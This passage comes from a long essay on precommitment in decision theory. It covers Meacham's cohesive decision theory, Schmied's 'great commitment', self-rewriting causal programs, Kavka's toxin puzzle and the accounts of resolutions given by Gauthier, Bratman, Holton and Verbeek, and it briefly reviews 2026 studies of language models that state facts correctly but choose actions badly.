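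The philosopher Christopher Meacham arrived at a similar rule by a different route. His paper *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) responds to Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who described agents that reach disaster through a series of individually sensible acts because they cannot bind themselves. In one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve, who will lose paradise only if she takes infinitely many. Taking any one slice does no harm, whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all. Arntzenius and his colleagues held that such a case does not count against a decision rule if the rule leads to disaster only when agents cannot bind themselves. Meacham argues that this defence has surprising implications elsewhere in decision theory, and that philosophers should reject it. Under his "cohesive" decision theory, agents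 do what they would have bound themselves to do. The theory has causal and evidential versions and, unlike Dai's, does not treat the agent as an algorithm.

Schmied considers Meacham's theory the closest academic relative of functional decision theory, and thinks the two give the same advice under the same assumptions about which outcomes depend on which acts. But he disagrees with Meacham about whether to call burning to death in Bomb* rational. A cohesive agent that does so acts rationally by its own theory, whereas Schmied's committed person does so while believing it irrational.

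Dai objected to this in a comment on Schmied's essay. He thought it made no sense to concede that people should force their future selves to be irrational before anyone had ruled out a more elegant account, in which an agent always does what is rational. He cared more about getting the meaning of "rational" right than about making the theory's recommendations palatable, partly because he had little idea what those recommendations were. Schmied answered that he meant the framing as a way to start a conversation, and that one could equally speak of two facets of rationality.

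Whether keeping the commitment counts as rational affects whether anyone will keep it. An updateless agent looking at the bomb concludes that it should take the left box. Schmied's committed person is also committed to the left box, but thinks the rational choice is the right box. Each time they think the situation through, they will find a sound argument for breaking their word. Someone who accepts Dai's view may still give in to fear, but their theory won't justify doing so. Schmied's version is easier to agree to but probably harder to keep, because a person who already thinks the promised act is a mistake needs little encouragement to abandon it.

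### From "it would be good" to "I am committed"

Even if it would be good to have made a general commitment to do whatever one would have committed to, it doesn't follow that an agent can make it just by wanting to. It would also be good to speak fluent Hungarian, but nobody can become fluent at will. The comparison is a little unfair, because people can make decisions at will, but it shows that we need a separate argument to get from wanting to be committed to being committed.

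Schmied argues that people do this all the time. Telling yourself to get up early tomorrow makes you do it even if you don't feel like it in the morning. Brains are physical systems, so thinking can change the state a brain will be in later. This is sometimes true, but getting up at six is a specific act at a specific time, only a night away, and it means losing an hour of sleep. Even this concrete commitment often fails. Schmied needs the same process to preserve an instruction that specifies neither an act nor an occasion, perhaps for decades, and then to overcome the fear of death. He concedes that whether anyone could follow the principle as far as Bomb* is "an empirical question", but in the next sentence he assures readers, without offering evidence, that they can precommit to it.

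His readers were less sure. One said that part of their mind tried to make the commitment while another part screamed that it would be stupid to do so without thinking. The same reader added that nobody becomes committed just by reading a phrase and trying to parse it. Under Schmied's Substack copy of the essay, a reader wrote that it might be psychologically possible but was "not as easy as flipping a switch". Schmied replied that it might be exactly that easy, because it depends on a moment of understanding. Another reader would give up a few hundred dollars, or even a larger sum, for a past self's sake, but wrote "I can't precommit that hard" about burning to death.

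These are people's guesses about themselves, and they could be wrong in either direction. If the last reader is right, though, the limit is a disadvantage even in cases much less extreme than Bomb*. A predictor responds to what people will actually do, so someone whose resolve gives out above a certain level of harm is safe from blackmailers who threaten less than that but remains a good target for anyone who threatens more. The commitment would then fail to protect against the most serious threats.

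### Which cases does it cover?

A person who means to keep the great commitment also has to know what it requires. One of Schmied's readers asked whether they had just precommitted to demanding $9 in every $10 ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide the money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If everyone knows that you always demand $9, the other player does best by accepting the remaining $1, so it seems that the commitment would have been a good one. But if the other player has already committed to refusing anything below $5, your commitment leaves you both with nothing. Whether a commitment would have been good therefore depends on what other people have committed to, and on who committed first.

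What the general commitment requires also depends on how much the past self is supposed to know. A commenter on the Substack copy pointed out that a person who commits today has reason to ignore only what they learn afterwards, because ignoring what they already know would seem worse by their present standards. On that reading, someone who knew before committing that Omega's coin had landed tails would not be committed to paying Omega, while a fully updateless agent would still pay. Schmied leaves the choice open. He considers finding the right answer the job of commitment theory, and reads several technical papers on updatelessness as contributions to it. The right commitment in Bomb* is also disputed, as one reader was quite sure that their present self, who isn't facing the boxes, would precommit to not dying.

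Schmied treats this vagueness as an advantage. When a reader worried about locking in a bad commitment, he replied that if it turned out to demand something crazy, "you can just decide that you didn't mean anything like that". This is reassuring, but it undermines most of the proposal, because a person looking at a live bomb has every motive to decide exactly that. Schmied also told another reader that people can work out whether the commitment applies only once they are in the situation, so the person interpreting it is the one with the strongest interest in an exception. pjeby warned in 2009 that someone who has only a method can still redo the calculation at a bad moment. The great commitment requires them to do the calculation at that moment, since they could not have done it earlier.

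### Causal decision theory plus precommitment

A LessWrong user asked in 2024 why anyone needs a new decision theory if precommitting solves these problems. Why not keep causal decision theory and precommit to whatever Parfit's hitchhiker and similar cases call for?

One participant answered that people mostly cannot precommit in the sense the theory needs. Someone who "precommits" to washing the dishes tomorrow will still have to decide tomorrow whether to do it, and the memory of the earlier decision is only a recommendation from a past self. Locking a phone in a safe with a timer is different, because it removes the later choice. An opponent replied that this is a fault in people, not in the theory, and that people should learn to precommit better. The opponent argued that nobody on a walk asks at every step whether to continue, and that people who never try to hold themselves to a plan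 will find that they can't. A third participant thought the two sides meant different things by "commitment". On this view, commitment in causal decision theory means using force to remove the later decision, as when a driver throws the steering wheel out of the window.

The walker is a good example of someone carrying out a plan without reconsidering it, but the walker has no new reason to stop. A causal agent facing Newcomb's boxes does have a reason to abandon its plan, because taking both boxes is the better choice under its own theory. A person who leaves the dishes unwashed out of laziness acts against their better judgement, whereas a causal agent that breaks its resolution and takes both boxes is following its better judgement. To get better at precommitting, the agent would have to learn to ignore its theory at the moment of choice.

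In November 2025 another writer on the forum accepted both halves of this. The writer argued that people who are choosing freely should take both boxes, but that people who get a real chance to precommit beforehand should use it. A commenter asked how to tell which situation one is in. The answer is easy for a person with a safe and a timer. A person who has merely resolved to take one box can still take both on reaching the boxes, and the advice for someone choosing freely is to do so. So anyone who follows this advice consistently gains nothing from a mere resolution, and a good predictor will know that.

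In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Wolfgang Spohn tries to show that causal theorists should take one box after all. He uses "reflexive" models, which represent how an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause its acts. In such a model, an early decision can cause both the prediction and the later act. A commenter on *reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem*, a LessWrong post, objected that Spohn assumes without argument that people can decide early. Another participant replied that, on a hundred-mile trip, they had stopped to rest at a place called Alderford so that tiredness would not override their determination to finish. The objector answered that the real decision about how far to go still happened at Alderford. Perhaps it did, but the earlier decision seems to have affected how the traveller handled that moment, which is more than a recommendation usually does. The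 earlier decision also covered only one trip and one distance.

### When the agent is a program

Many of these writers have a program in mind rather than a person, and once a program has chosen a commitment, it can be trivial to give it that commitment. A participant in the discussion of *reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem* showed how to turn any decision procedure into a precommitting program by adding only a stored table and one "if" statement. Given a description of the situation, the new program returns the decision stored for it if there is one, and otherwise runs the original procedure.

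A program that uses causal decision theory could store "take one box" before the predictor examines it, and later take one box without calculating anything. This works, but only for situations on the program's list of commitments, each of which ties one act to one situation. In any other situation, the program goes back to its old procedure. To cover unforeseen cases, the programmer would have to replace that procedure with one that works out the best policy, which amounts to writing an updateless agent.

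Whether a causal program would make that replacement for itself can depend on when it gets the chance. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, a program will play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The program can rewrite itself either before or after it is copied. Before the copying, a causal program makes itself cooperate, because the copy will inherit the rewrite and so it expects 2 instead of 1. After the copying, it has the same preferences but regards the copy's behaviour as beyond its influence, so it sees no point in a rewrite and defects.

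A causal program will therefore rewrite itself to respect only those predictions that its rewrite can still affect. Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry on a site of explanatory articles, uses that name for the program that results. In Newcomb's problem, its choice depends on when the predictor examined the code:

| The predictor examined | Unmodified causal program | Causal program after its rewrite | Functional program |
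|---|---|---|---|
| The code before any rewrite | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
| The code after any rewrite | Both boxes | One box | One box |

An enemy could exploit the gap. Soares and Fallenstein return to the researcher with the virus, who this time has stolen the program's original code. The program learns of the theft and can still rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. If it were the kind of program that would now make itself refuse to pay, the researcher could deduce this from the old code and would leave it alone. But a causal program reasons that the researcher is studying a copy, and that it can't now change what the copy does. If the copy gives in, the researcher will release the virus anyway, and a program that has made itself refuse will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. So the program doesn't rewrite itself, and Soares and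 Fallenstein calculate that it might even pay $49 million to avoid being rewritten.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a functional agent has no need to rewrite itself. When it receives a blackmail letter, it associates paying with a world in which it loses $1,000, and refusing with a world in which the letter never came, so it refuses. They admit that the second world is impossible, since the letter has come, but reply that causal agents also reason about impossible worlds whenever they imagine outwitting a predictor who in fact foresees their choices. They claim that their theory is stable under this kind of reflection only for fair problems, and only "so far as we know".

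Yudkowsky raised the same difficulty in a comment on Schmied's Substack copy. He said that a causal agent that makes a grand commitment turns into Son of CDT, which differs from a functional agent and "loses all precommitment races". Schmied replied that the difference doesn't matter for humans, because nobody has predicted their earlier selves in enough detail to tell the two kinds of agent apart. That is a fair answer for people, whose minds nobody can copy, but it fails for a program when someone else has a copy of its old code.

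### Language models with the right facts and the wrong act

A user can write a rule into a language model's instructions, and a developer can train the model on examples of following it, but neither adds code that recognises the situation and returns a stored act. Two studies from October 2026 looked at how far models act on what they have already worked out. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested 17 fast systems, which pick from a list of options without writing out any reasoning, on 19,663 situations from simulated households, customer service and similar tasks. They used the reasoning model GPT-6.1 as a comparison. For each situation they asked what to do next and, separately, factual questions such as whether the last action had succeeded. Among the six most accurate systems, 73 to 85 per cent of wrong choices came in situations where the system had answered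 every factual question correctly. Some of the choices marked wrong were not really mistakes. In one simulator, 96 per cent of the GPT-6.1 choices marked wrong despite correct factual answers were as good as the official choice.

The factual questions might also have missed something that the choice required, so Li and colleagues built 1,200 situations in which the questions covered everything needed. Each situation came with four rules in order and an instruction to apply the first one whose condition held. JEV, a commercial system, answered nearly all the factual questions correctly, and it chose correctly every time when it received only the facts. When it had to find the facts in a history of events and apply the rules in the same step, it chose correctly 79 per cent of the time. This rose to 97 per cent when the request included its own earlier answers. So JEV could find the facts and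 apply the rules, but often failed when it had to do both at once. Not every system had this weakness. The open model Gemma-4-31B chose correctly from the history 99 per cent of the time, and most of GPT-6.1's errors came from misreading a fact.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied one small model, gpt-oss-20b, as it moved through a grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They used 200 attempts, comprising 3,194 decisions, to estimate the model's beliefs from its internal activity and its preferences from its choices. They then calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best move given those beliefs. The average loss was 0.467 when they forced the model to move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. In three cases, the model correctly stated in its output that a wall blocked its way but still moved into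 it. The averages deserve some caution because the estimated preferences predicted only 29 per cent of new moves before reasoning and 45 per cent after it, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among the four directions.

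## Forming an intention and keeping it

Some of Schmied's readers doubted that they could commit themselves just by deciding to. Philosophers have argued about a similar difficulty since 1983, when Gregory Kavka published a case in which someone has an excellent reason to form an intention and could easily carry it out, but still seems unable to form it.

### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who shows you a vial of toxin. Drinking it would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you have that intention. Once the money is in your account, you are free to change your mind about drinking.

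The million dollars is hard to win, even though most people would gladly accept a day's illness for it. You can see that by tomorrow afternoon the money will either be in your account or not, and that drinking will only make you ill. So you expect not to drink, and someone who expects at midnight not to drink doesn't intend to drink. You also can't plan to form the intention and drop it after midnight, because a person who plans to drop an intention doesn't really have it.

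Kavka rules out the obvious tricks for forming the intention to drink. If you fail to drink, you may not have a contract that gives everything you own to your least favourite political party, or a hitman hired to kill you. You may not get a hypnotist to implant the intention or arrange to forget the facts. You can't persuade yourself that only people who drank got the money, because nobody has had the offer before. Kavka allows that a promise to yourself might work if you were one of the "strange people" who take pride in never breaking such promises, but stipulates that you are not.

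Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out the reasoning in steps:

1. Nothing you do tomorrow afternoon can affect whether you have won the money.
2. So you will have no good reason to drink the toxin.
3. You will have a substantial reason not to drink it, because it will hurt.
4. You know all this tonight.
5. You cannot intend to do something that you rightly believe you will have no good reason to do and a substantial reason not to do.
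6. So you cannot form the intention, and you cannot win the money.

Kavka's explanation is that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting, rather than orders that people give themselves. If they were orders, you would only have to watch the clock and give the order at midnight. The million dollars is a reason to have the intention, but it isn't a reason to drink. Kavka compares intending with believing. A large reward for believing that the moon is made of cheese would give you a reason to want the belief, but no evidence for it.

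The fifth step is the most doubtful. Mele (1992) challenges it in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* with an example about a man named Ted. An evil genius makes sure that Ted drinks any non-fatal toxin near him, unless he is going to drink it intentionally anyway. Ted also never loses an intention unless he deliberately gives it up for a reason. When the billionaire makes his offer, Ted sees that he will drink the toxin whatever he intends, so he will have no reason to give up an intention to drink it. He therefore forms the intention and wins the money, although he has no more reason to drink than anyone else.

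Mele concludes that the rest of us can't intend to drink the toxin because we are convinced that we won't even try to, and nobody can intend to do something while convinced that they won't try. In *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, Rudy-Hiller (2019) argues that there is a deeper explanation. He thinks Ted has a motive that will explain his drinking, though not justify it, and ordinary people can foresee that they will have no such motive.

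Rudy-Hiller also describes cases in which people form intentions partly for the sake of having them. Someone who has to choose between two options may settle on one now just to stop thinking about it and get on with other work. This is easy when they expect to carry out the choice. In Kavka's toxin puzzle, the agent would benefit from intending to drink the toxin but can clearly foresee that they won't drink it. The prediction that matters is therefore the agent's own, whereas in Newcomb's problem it is someone else's. A person with good grounds for thinking they always do what they resolve to do could win the million, but wanting the money would not be enough for someone who knows they usually reconsider.

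### Can a good plan justify a bad act?

The philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen think a rational person can win the money because you will have a good reason to drink. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that being rational means deliberating in the way that best serves your concerns, even when this doesn't pick the best act at each moment. You can get the million if you stick to plans that were worth adopting, but not if you always pick the best act of the moment. McClennen therefore defends resolute choice as fully rational, and both philosophers conclude that if you did well to adopt the plan of drinking, you are rationally required to drink.

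Gauthier's argument compares whole courses of action:

| Course | Money | Illness | Can you plan it at midnight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intend to drink, then drink | $1,000,000 | One day | Yes, according to Gauthier |
| Intend to drink, then change your mind | $1,000,000 | None | No |
| Never intend to drink | $0 | None | Yes |

Changing your mind would give the best result, but Gauthier denies that you can choose this course of action, because if you plan to change your mind, you don't have the intention. Of the two remaining courses, the one that includes drinking is much better. Gauthier argues that a rational person will therefore adopt it and will still have reason to follow it when the time comes to drink.

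Levy agrees that the plan is rational but denies that this makes each part of it rational. Gauthier judges the plan by comparing its outcome with that of the alternative plan. By the same standard, drinking is plainly irrational, because its outcome is worse than that of not drinking. Gauthier would have to show why the standard applies to a plan but not to the acts within it. Levy finds no argument for this in Gauthier's work, apart from the claim that people who follow good plans do better overall. That claim could be true even if some good plans contain irrational acts.

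Mele's Ted is also a problem for Gauthier's argument. As Levy reconstructs it, the argument assumes that people can expect to act against their preferences only if they believe that doing so is in their interest. Ted expects to drink without believing this. According to Rudy-Hiller, Mele also thinks it might not be rational for Ted to carry out his intention, even though it was rational to form it. Mele later criticised Gauthier and McClennen directly over this link between forming an intention rationally and acting on it rationally, in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (1996).

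If Gauthier is right, though, adopting his theory could change what a person can do. Someone who accepts it, and expects to keep accepting it, will expect to find drinking the toxin rational tomorrow, which removes Kavka's obstacle to intending tonight to drink it. The million dollars therefore gives everyone a motive to accept the theory. But as Levy points out, the benefits of accepting a principle do not show that it is true. Someone who accepted the theory for the money could notice this before it is time to drink tomorrow afternoon.

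Gauthier allows people to abandon a plan if carrying it out would leave them worse off than if they had never made it. Under this rule, Parfit's hitchhiker must still pay when he reaches his front door, because he is better off at home without his $1,000 than he would have been in the desert. The person looking at a live bomb in Bomb* may abandon the great commitment, because keeping it means burning to death, and without it they would have spent a few hours cleaning up glitter. Someone whose coin lands tails in counterfactual mugging may also abandon the commitment, since they would still have their $100 if they had never made it. Gauthier's rule is therefore much weaker than Schmied's, which requires people to keep a commitment that was a good bet even after they have lost the bet.

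### Bratman's test of later regret

The philosopher Michael Bratman agrees that plans can make it rational to act against a present preference, but thinks it would be irrational to drink the toxin. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999), he starts from two reasons people plan. They have too little time and attention to think everything through afresh, and they can't coordinate with others, or with themselves, unless they can predict what they will do. If they reconsidered a plan at every step, it would neither save them thought nor help them coordinate.

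Bratman also holds that a person can form an intention through deliberation only if they expect acting on it to be rational. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe two simple views that he rejects. On the first, only the preferences you have when you act count, so you will give in to every temptation that changes them. On the second, only the preferences you had when you made the resolution count, so you become something like a machine locked into its program, with no say in what you are doing now.

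His own proposal adds a test of later regret. On this test, you should keep to a plan if you would be glad at the end that you had kept to it and would regret having dropped it. *Resolution and Resolve* (Bruxvoort 2023) discusses one of his examples, in which a woman called Ann likes to read after dinner. She knows that a second beer will leave her unable to concentrate, so she plans to have only one. After drinking it, she briefly prefers a second beer to the book, though she doesn't feel compelled to have one. But she can foresee that by the end of the evening she will be glad if she refused and sorry if she didn't, so the plan passes the test.

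By the end of tomorrow you will have the million whether or not you drank the toxin. Drinking it would only make you ill, and you wouldn't regret having skipped it. You can work this out tonight, so you can't expect drinking to be rational, and on Bratman's view you therefore can't rationally settle on doing it.

Gauthier compares keeping a plan with never having made it, while Bratman compares keeping it with dropping it now. This gives them different answers in several of the cases discussed so far:

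| Case | Gauthier's comparison | Bratman's test |
|---|---|---|
| The toxin, once you have the million | Drink | Don't drink |
| Parfit's hitchhiker at his front door | Pay | Don't pay |
| Ann, after her first beer | Depends which of her preferences counts | Refuse the second beer |
| Bomb*, with a live bomb in the left box | Take the right box | Take the right box |

Ann's case is unclear for Gauthier because, judged by her preference during dinner, she would have been better off without the plan. Bratman's test helps with this kind of temporary change in what a person wants, but not when the act can no longer bring about the benefit that made the plan attractive. A hitchhiker who cares only about getting home and keeping his money, for example, will not regret having kept it. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent who takes only box B and finds the million will wish it had taken the other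 $1,000 too.

The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Bratman allows that regret is sometimes misguided, so his test has exceptions. In later work, he moved away from the idea that rational people act against their current preferences and suggested that they may instead be under rational pressure to change them. In practice, though, Ann expects to feel the regret only later in the evening. If she discounts later regret as steeply as later pleasure, it may have little influence on her while the beer is in front of her.

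### Willpower as leaving the question closed

Bratman's test is for deciding which plans a person should keep. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003), the philosopher Richard Holton asks how people manage to keep them. He first distinguishes weakness of will from akrasia. Holton calls a man akratic but not weak-willed if he is convinced that he ought to give up meat, has never intended to, and so acts against his own judgement whenever he eats a steak. A man who has repeatedly vowed to give it up and keeps succumbing is weak-willed, because he abandons his resolutions too readily. By this standard, someone who merely agrees with the arguments for one-boxing has not made a resolution that they could keep or abandon.

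Holton defines a resolution as an intention that someone forms partly to defeat desires they expect to have later. For example, you decide in the morning to work in the evening because you know that by then you will want to do something else. Holton says people experience keeping a resolution as effort, and he thinks the effort goes into refusing to reopen the question. He sees this experience as an objection to a common view of motivation, on which you do whatever you most want to do, so a resolution can help only by adding to your wants.

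Holton distinguishes three things someone can do with a resolution. Revising it means changing it. Reconsidering it means suspending it while deciding whether to change it. Rehearsing it means reminding oneself of it, and perhaps of the reasons for it, while it stays in force. In principle, a person could reconsider a resolution and then reaffirm it. But Holton compares suspending a resolution under strong temptation to taking the bolts out of a sluice gate just to feel the force of the water. Once the bolts are out, you can't hold the water back.

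People usually can't avoid reconsidering their resolutions by never thinking about them. Someone who gets up at six every day to run may eventually do it without thinking, but by then they no longer need willpower. For a smoker who has resolved to stop, lighting up is automatic, so they have to watch what their hands are doing, which means thinking about cigarettes. So they need to rehearse the resolution without reconsidering it.

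Holton argues that people can avoid reconsidering an intention, even though trying not to think about something tends to bring it to mind, because reconsidering takes several steps and they can stop partway through. If someone asks you not to think through your route to work, you may be unable to avoid picturing your front door, but you can stop before you picture the office. A smoker can't prevent the thought of a cigarette, but may be able to avoid working through the case for having one. Rehearsing the benefits of holding out also has risks. Holton cites research in which people who dwelt on those benefits became more likely to give in when the benefits were not much larger than the temptation.

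Holton's main evidence comes from Walter Mischel's experiments on children. Mischel and his colleagues told each child that they could ring a bell at any time and get one cookie, or wait until an adult came back and get two. Children who could see either reward did much worse than those who could see neither, although Mischel had expected that seeing the reward for waiting would help. The successful children covered their eyes, sang or invented games, and occasionally repeated quietly that they were waiting for two cookies, and one fell asleep. Holton suggests that the sight of the cookies made the children reconsider. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that seeing a cookie makes a child want it more.

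Holton also cited experiments in which people who had resisted chocolate gave up sooner on a puzzle, which seemed to show that willpower tires like a muscle. Large replication attempts have since found little or no effect, so this part of his case is now weak. He had already conceded that the experiments gave no evidence that willpower works by blocking reconsideration.

### When refusing to reconsider is reasonable

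Holton thinks keeping a resolution is sometimes stubborn. Suppose you resolve to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like, and after a day your thirst is far worse than you imagined. He would call it stubborn to carry on. He also thinks it isn't weak-willed to drop a resolution when you learn that it rested on a mistake, unless the temptation itself led you to see a mistake. He gives a practical defense of refusing to reconsider, which is that people who can do it are better at achieving their long-term goals.

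The toxin puzzle is a hard case for this view, and Holton divides it into two questions. He agrees with Bratman that if you reconsider once you have the million, you should decide not to drink. Whether you should reconsider is less clear. The intention has served its purpose, which is normally a good reason to reconsider. But the resolution was meant to overcome your desire to avoid the illness, and that is a reason not to reconsider.

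He doubts that anyone could solve the problem by recognising it as a toxin case and deciding not to reconsider, because he argues that deciding whether to reconsider is already reconsidering. So the refusal has to come from habit, and people don't form habits for situations they never meet. He imagines a world in which a perverse god gives the necessities of life only to people who intend to endure pointless suffering afterwards. Parents there would train their children never to reconsider such intentions, and he thinks these habits would be perfectly rational.

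A more realistic example is a pair of people who agree to do each other a big favour. The one who receives help first has nothing further to gain by returning it, and if the other foresees this, neither gets any help. People who habitually return favours without asking whether doing so still benefits them can make such agreements. Parfit's hitchhiker would get home if he had this habit and the driver could see it.

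In a later book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Holton describes a resolution as a pair of intentions: one to do the act, and another not to let contrary desires deflect you. Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, objects that the second intention is just as open to temptation as the first. A smoker who is ready to drop the intention not to smoke could equally drop the intention not to be deflected. Bruxvoort extends the objection to accounts that replace the second intention with a desire to keep the resolution. Even if a person has separate reasons for that desire, temptation makes the reasons for giving in much more vivid. These objections seem right about anything that works by giving the person one more attitude to weigh against temptation. They have less force against a trained habit, which works by preventing that weighing, but a habit takes time to build and covers only the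 kinds of situation in which someone has practised it.

### Causal and rational commitment

Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, distinguishes two ways in which an earlier decision might settle a later act. In his version of the Ulysses story, Ulysses is an office worker in Troy who walks home past a bar called the Sirens. He would rather go home to dinner with Penelope, but he knows that when his friends call out to him he will prefer to join them. The political theorist Jon Elster recommends changing the options in such cases, for example by taking a street that doesn't pass the bar. Verbeek calls this causal commitment, which other writers call binding. With rational commitment, Ulysses could still walk into the bar, but his earlier decision makes it irrational for him to do so.

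The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro tried to bring the two together. He argued that a genuine decision removes the other options, so once Ulysses has really decided to go home, he can't do anything else. Verbeek replies that people could then cure weakness of will just by genuinely deciding to do the right thing. It would also mean that nobody ever fails to carry out a genuine decision, so anyone who ends up in the bar can't really have decided to go home. The same objection applies to Schmied's claim that telling yourself to get up early makes you do it.

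Verbeek's account of rational commitment rests on Ulysses' distrust of his own later judgement. Ulysses will have to decide quickly outside the bar, with his friends shouting, and he may misjudge what the evening is worth to him. He therefore has good reason to decide beforehand and ignore what he later prefers. Not every expected change of mind gives someone a reason to do this. Verbeek contrasts Ulysses with Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls disgusting but expects, from watching older boys, that his feelings will change. Mark has no reason to bind himself to a life of chastity, because what is good for him really will change.

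This gives a useful rule for when to use each kind of commitment. Someone who expects their values to change for good reasons needs neither. Someone who expects clouded judgement should decide in advance and stick to the decision. Someone who expects to be unable to act on their decision should change their options. But we can't tell from this rule whether Ulysses will go home. He can be rationally committed to going home while still sitting in the bar. Verbeek can then say that Ulysses made a mistake, but the commitment hasn't made him leave.

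In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* (2022), Andreou is more hopeful about what rational commitment can do. She defines resoluteness as willingness to stick to a plan even when you believe it conflicts with your present preferences. If rational people can be resolute, she argues, then going to the trouble of removing or penalising options may be needlessly roundabout, and only irrationally irresolute people would need to do it. She adds that such devices aren't always easy to find or set up, and that a procrastinator may sincerely want one but keep putting off arranging it.

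One of her examples shows that a plan can fail even when the person does not discount the future at all. J wants to be about as trim as he was when he got married, but he enjoys brownies, and no single bite will make more than a trivial difference to his figure. Whatever he does later, it seems better on balance to eat this bite. The same is true of every bite after it, so he never gets thin. Correct reasoning about each bite leads to a result that J thinks is worse than restraint, so he needs something that stops him from judging every bite on its merits.

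Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that this has to be a resolution. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia recounts, someone takes a break from an important memo to browse the web. No single extra second of browsing will prevent them from finishing the memo, but enough extra seconds will. They have to stop in time to finish, but they don't have to fix the moment beforehand. This is a fair point about what rationality requires, but it may be less useful as advice to J, because a person who is free to stop at any bite can always choose a later one.

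### Can an intention justify itself?

If a resolution can make it rational to do something that would otherwise be irrational, people seem able to create reasons for an act just by resolving to do it. Bratman called this bootstrapping and considered it unacceptable, because intending to do something foolish doesn't make it sensible.

Holton illustrates the problem with a young, healthy smoker who has good reason to give up soon. This morning's cigarette will do her almost no harm and will help her start the day well. She has no reason to refuse it if she has resolved to stop next week, but if she has resolved to stop today, refusing seems reasonable and smoking seems weak, even though nothing else differs between the two cases.

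He answers that a resolution gives her a reason against reconsidering, which is different from a reason against smoking. If she does reopen the question, the earlier resolution is just one consideration among many, and it may well lose. He compares her to people living under a god who punishes every correct long division. They could train themselves to get the answers wrong, which would be irrational, or avoid long division, which would be inconvenient but perfectly rational. Refusing to reconsider is like avoiding the division. This meets the objection, but it makes the smoker's success depend entirely on not reopening the question.

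The philosopher John Broome instead distinguishes reasons, which people weigh against each other, from requirements, which are strict but can often be met in more than one way. In Broome's view, when Ulysses decides to go home, he comes under a requirement either to go or to give up the decision, but he gains no new reason to go. Verbeek objects that this makes the decision too easy to escape, since Ulysses can satisfy the requirement by changing his mind outside the bar.

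Verbeek also argues that decisions sometimes do create reasons. A mother has one treat and two equally deserving children, so she decides to toss a coin and give the treat to Peter on heads and Jane on tails. It lands tails. Fairness now requires her to give the treat to Jane, although Peter would have been owed it if she had assigned heads and tails the other way round. The example is convincing, but it depends on fairness between two people, and it is less clear that Ulysses treats anyone unfairly if he has a beer.

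Govert den Hartogh's answer fits Ulysses better. He compares an earlier decision to a doctor's advice, which gives a patient a reason to take antibiotics because the doctor is better placed to judge. The decision to go home has authority over Ulysses as long as his earlier self was the better judge, and loses it if Ulysses later learns something important or has time to think clearly. Verbeek accepts this as an account of Ulysses, though not of every decision. Den Hartogh's account also explains why nobody can make a silly act rational by resolving to do it, since a silly resolution has no such authority.

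Others accept that resolutions give people reasons. Bales and Handfield (2021) think this is the simplest way to explain how someone can rationally keep a resolution after both their desires and their judgement have shifted. Sun, in *The Normative Power of Resolutions*, takes a similar view and replies to the bootstrapping objection.

Den Hartogh's answer doesn't extend to the toxin puzzle. Your earlier self was no better at judging whether to drink, and knew as well as you do that drinking would only cause pain. The same is true of a causal agent in front of Newcomb's boxes. When it resolved to take one box, it was better placed to influence the predictor, but it was no better at judging what to do once she had made her prediction.

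### Intending to follow a theory

Holton's smoker has resolved not to smoke. When someone offers her a cigarette, she can keep her resolution by not reconsidering whether to smoke, and if she finds herself weighing the pleasures of this particular cigarette, she can recognise that something has gone wrong. Now suppose that someone has resolved to follow a decision theory that tells them to work out the best option whenever they face a choice. To keep that resolution, they have to do the kind of weighing that the smoker has to avoid.

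An agent may be extremely resolute about following a decision theory and still get no help in sticking to any particular act. For example, a causal agent that drops its plan to take one box in Newcomb's problem is still keeping its resolution to follow causal decision theory. J has the same trouble with brownies if his theory tells him to judge each bite by its effects.

General plans can be useful. Verbeek, following Bratman, points out that most plans are partial. Someone who plans to attend a conference can choose sessions later, but the plan immediately rules out a faculty meeting on the same day. But a plan to do whatever a theory recommends rules out nothing until the agent has applied the theory to the case, and by then the temptation may already be present.

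Someone who follows functional decision theory can recalculate in front of Newcomb's boxes without harm, as long as they do it correctly. But Holton thought that strong desires often corrupt a person's judgement, so that they sincerely reach a conclusion they would have rejected when calmer.

Someone could adopt a theory that includes an instruction not to recalculate, as McClennen's in effect does. The protection would then come from that instruction, which would have to identify the plans it covers. If it covered all of them, its followers would keep carrying out plans that had stopped making sense, a fault that J. J. C. Smart called rule-worship in certain moral theories. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, tries to avoid this by limiting his defence to cases where people stick to a plan out of habit, without deliberating. Holton's discussion of the toxin puzzle suggests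 that such habits develop in situations people meet often, and few people often face Newcomb's problem.

Holton (2017) observes in *We don't torture* that people typically frame moral resolutions in terms of acts such as torture, murder and theft, and connects this with the way resolutions overcome the rationalisations that temptation produces. An interrogator who has resolved not to torture has to recognise torture when someone proposes it. One who has resolved to do whatever has the best consequences has to estimate what the prisoner knows, how many lives it might save and whether he would talk, and can get any of these wrong. The first interrogator can still argue that a particular technique doesn't count as torture, but has much less room to rationalise.

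## Deciding one case as if deciding every similar case

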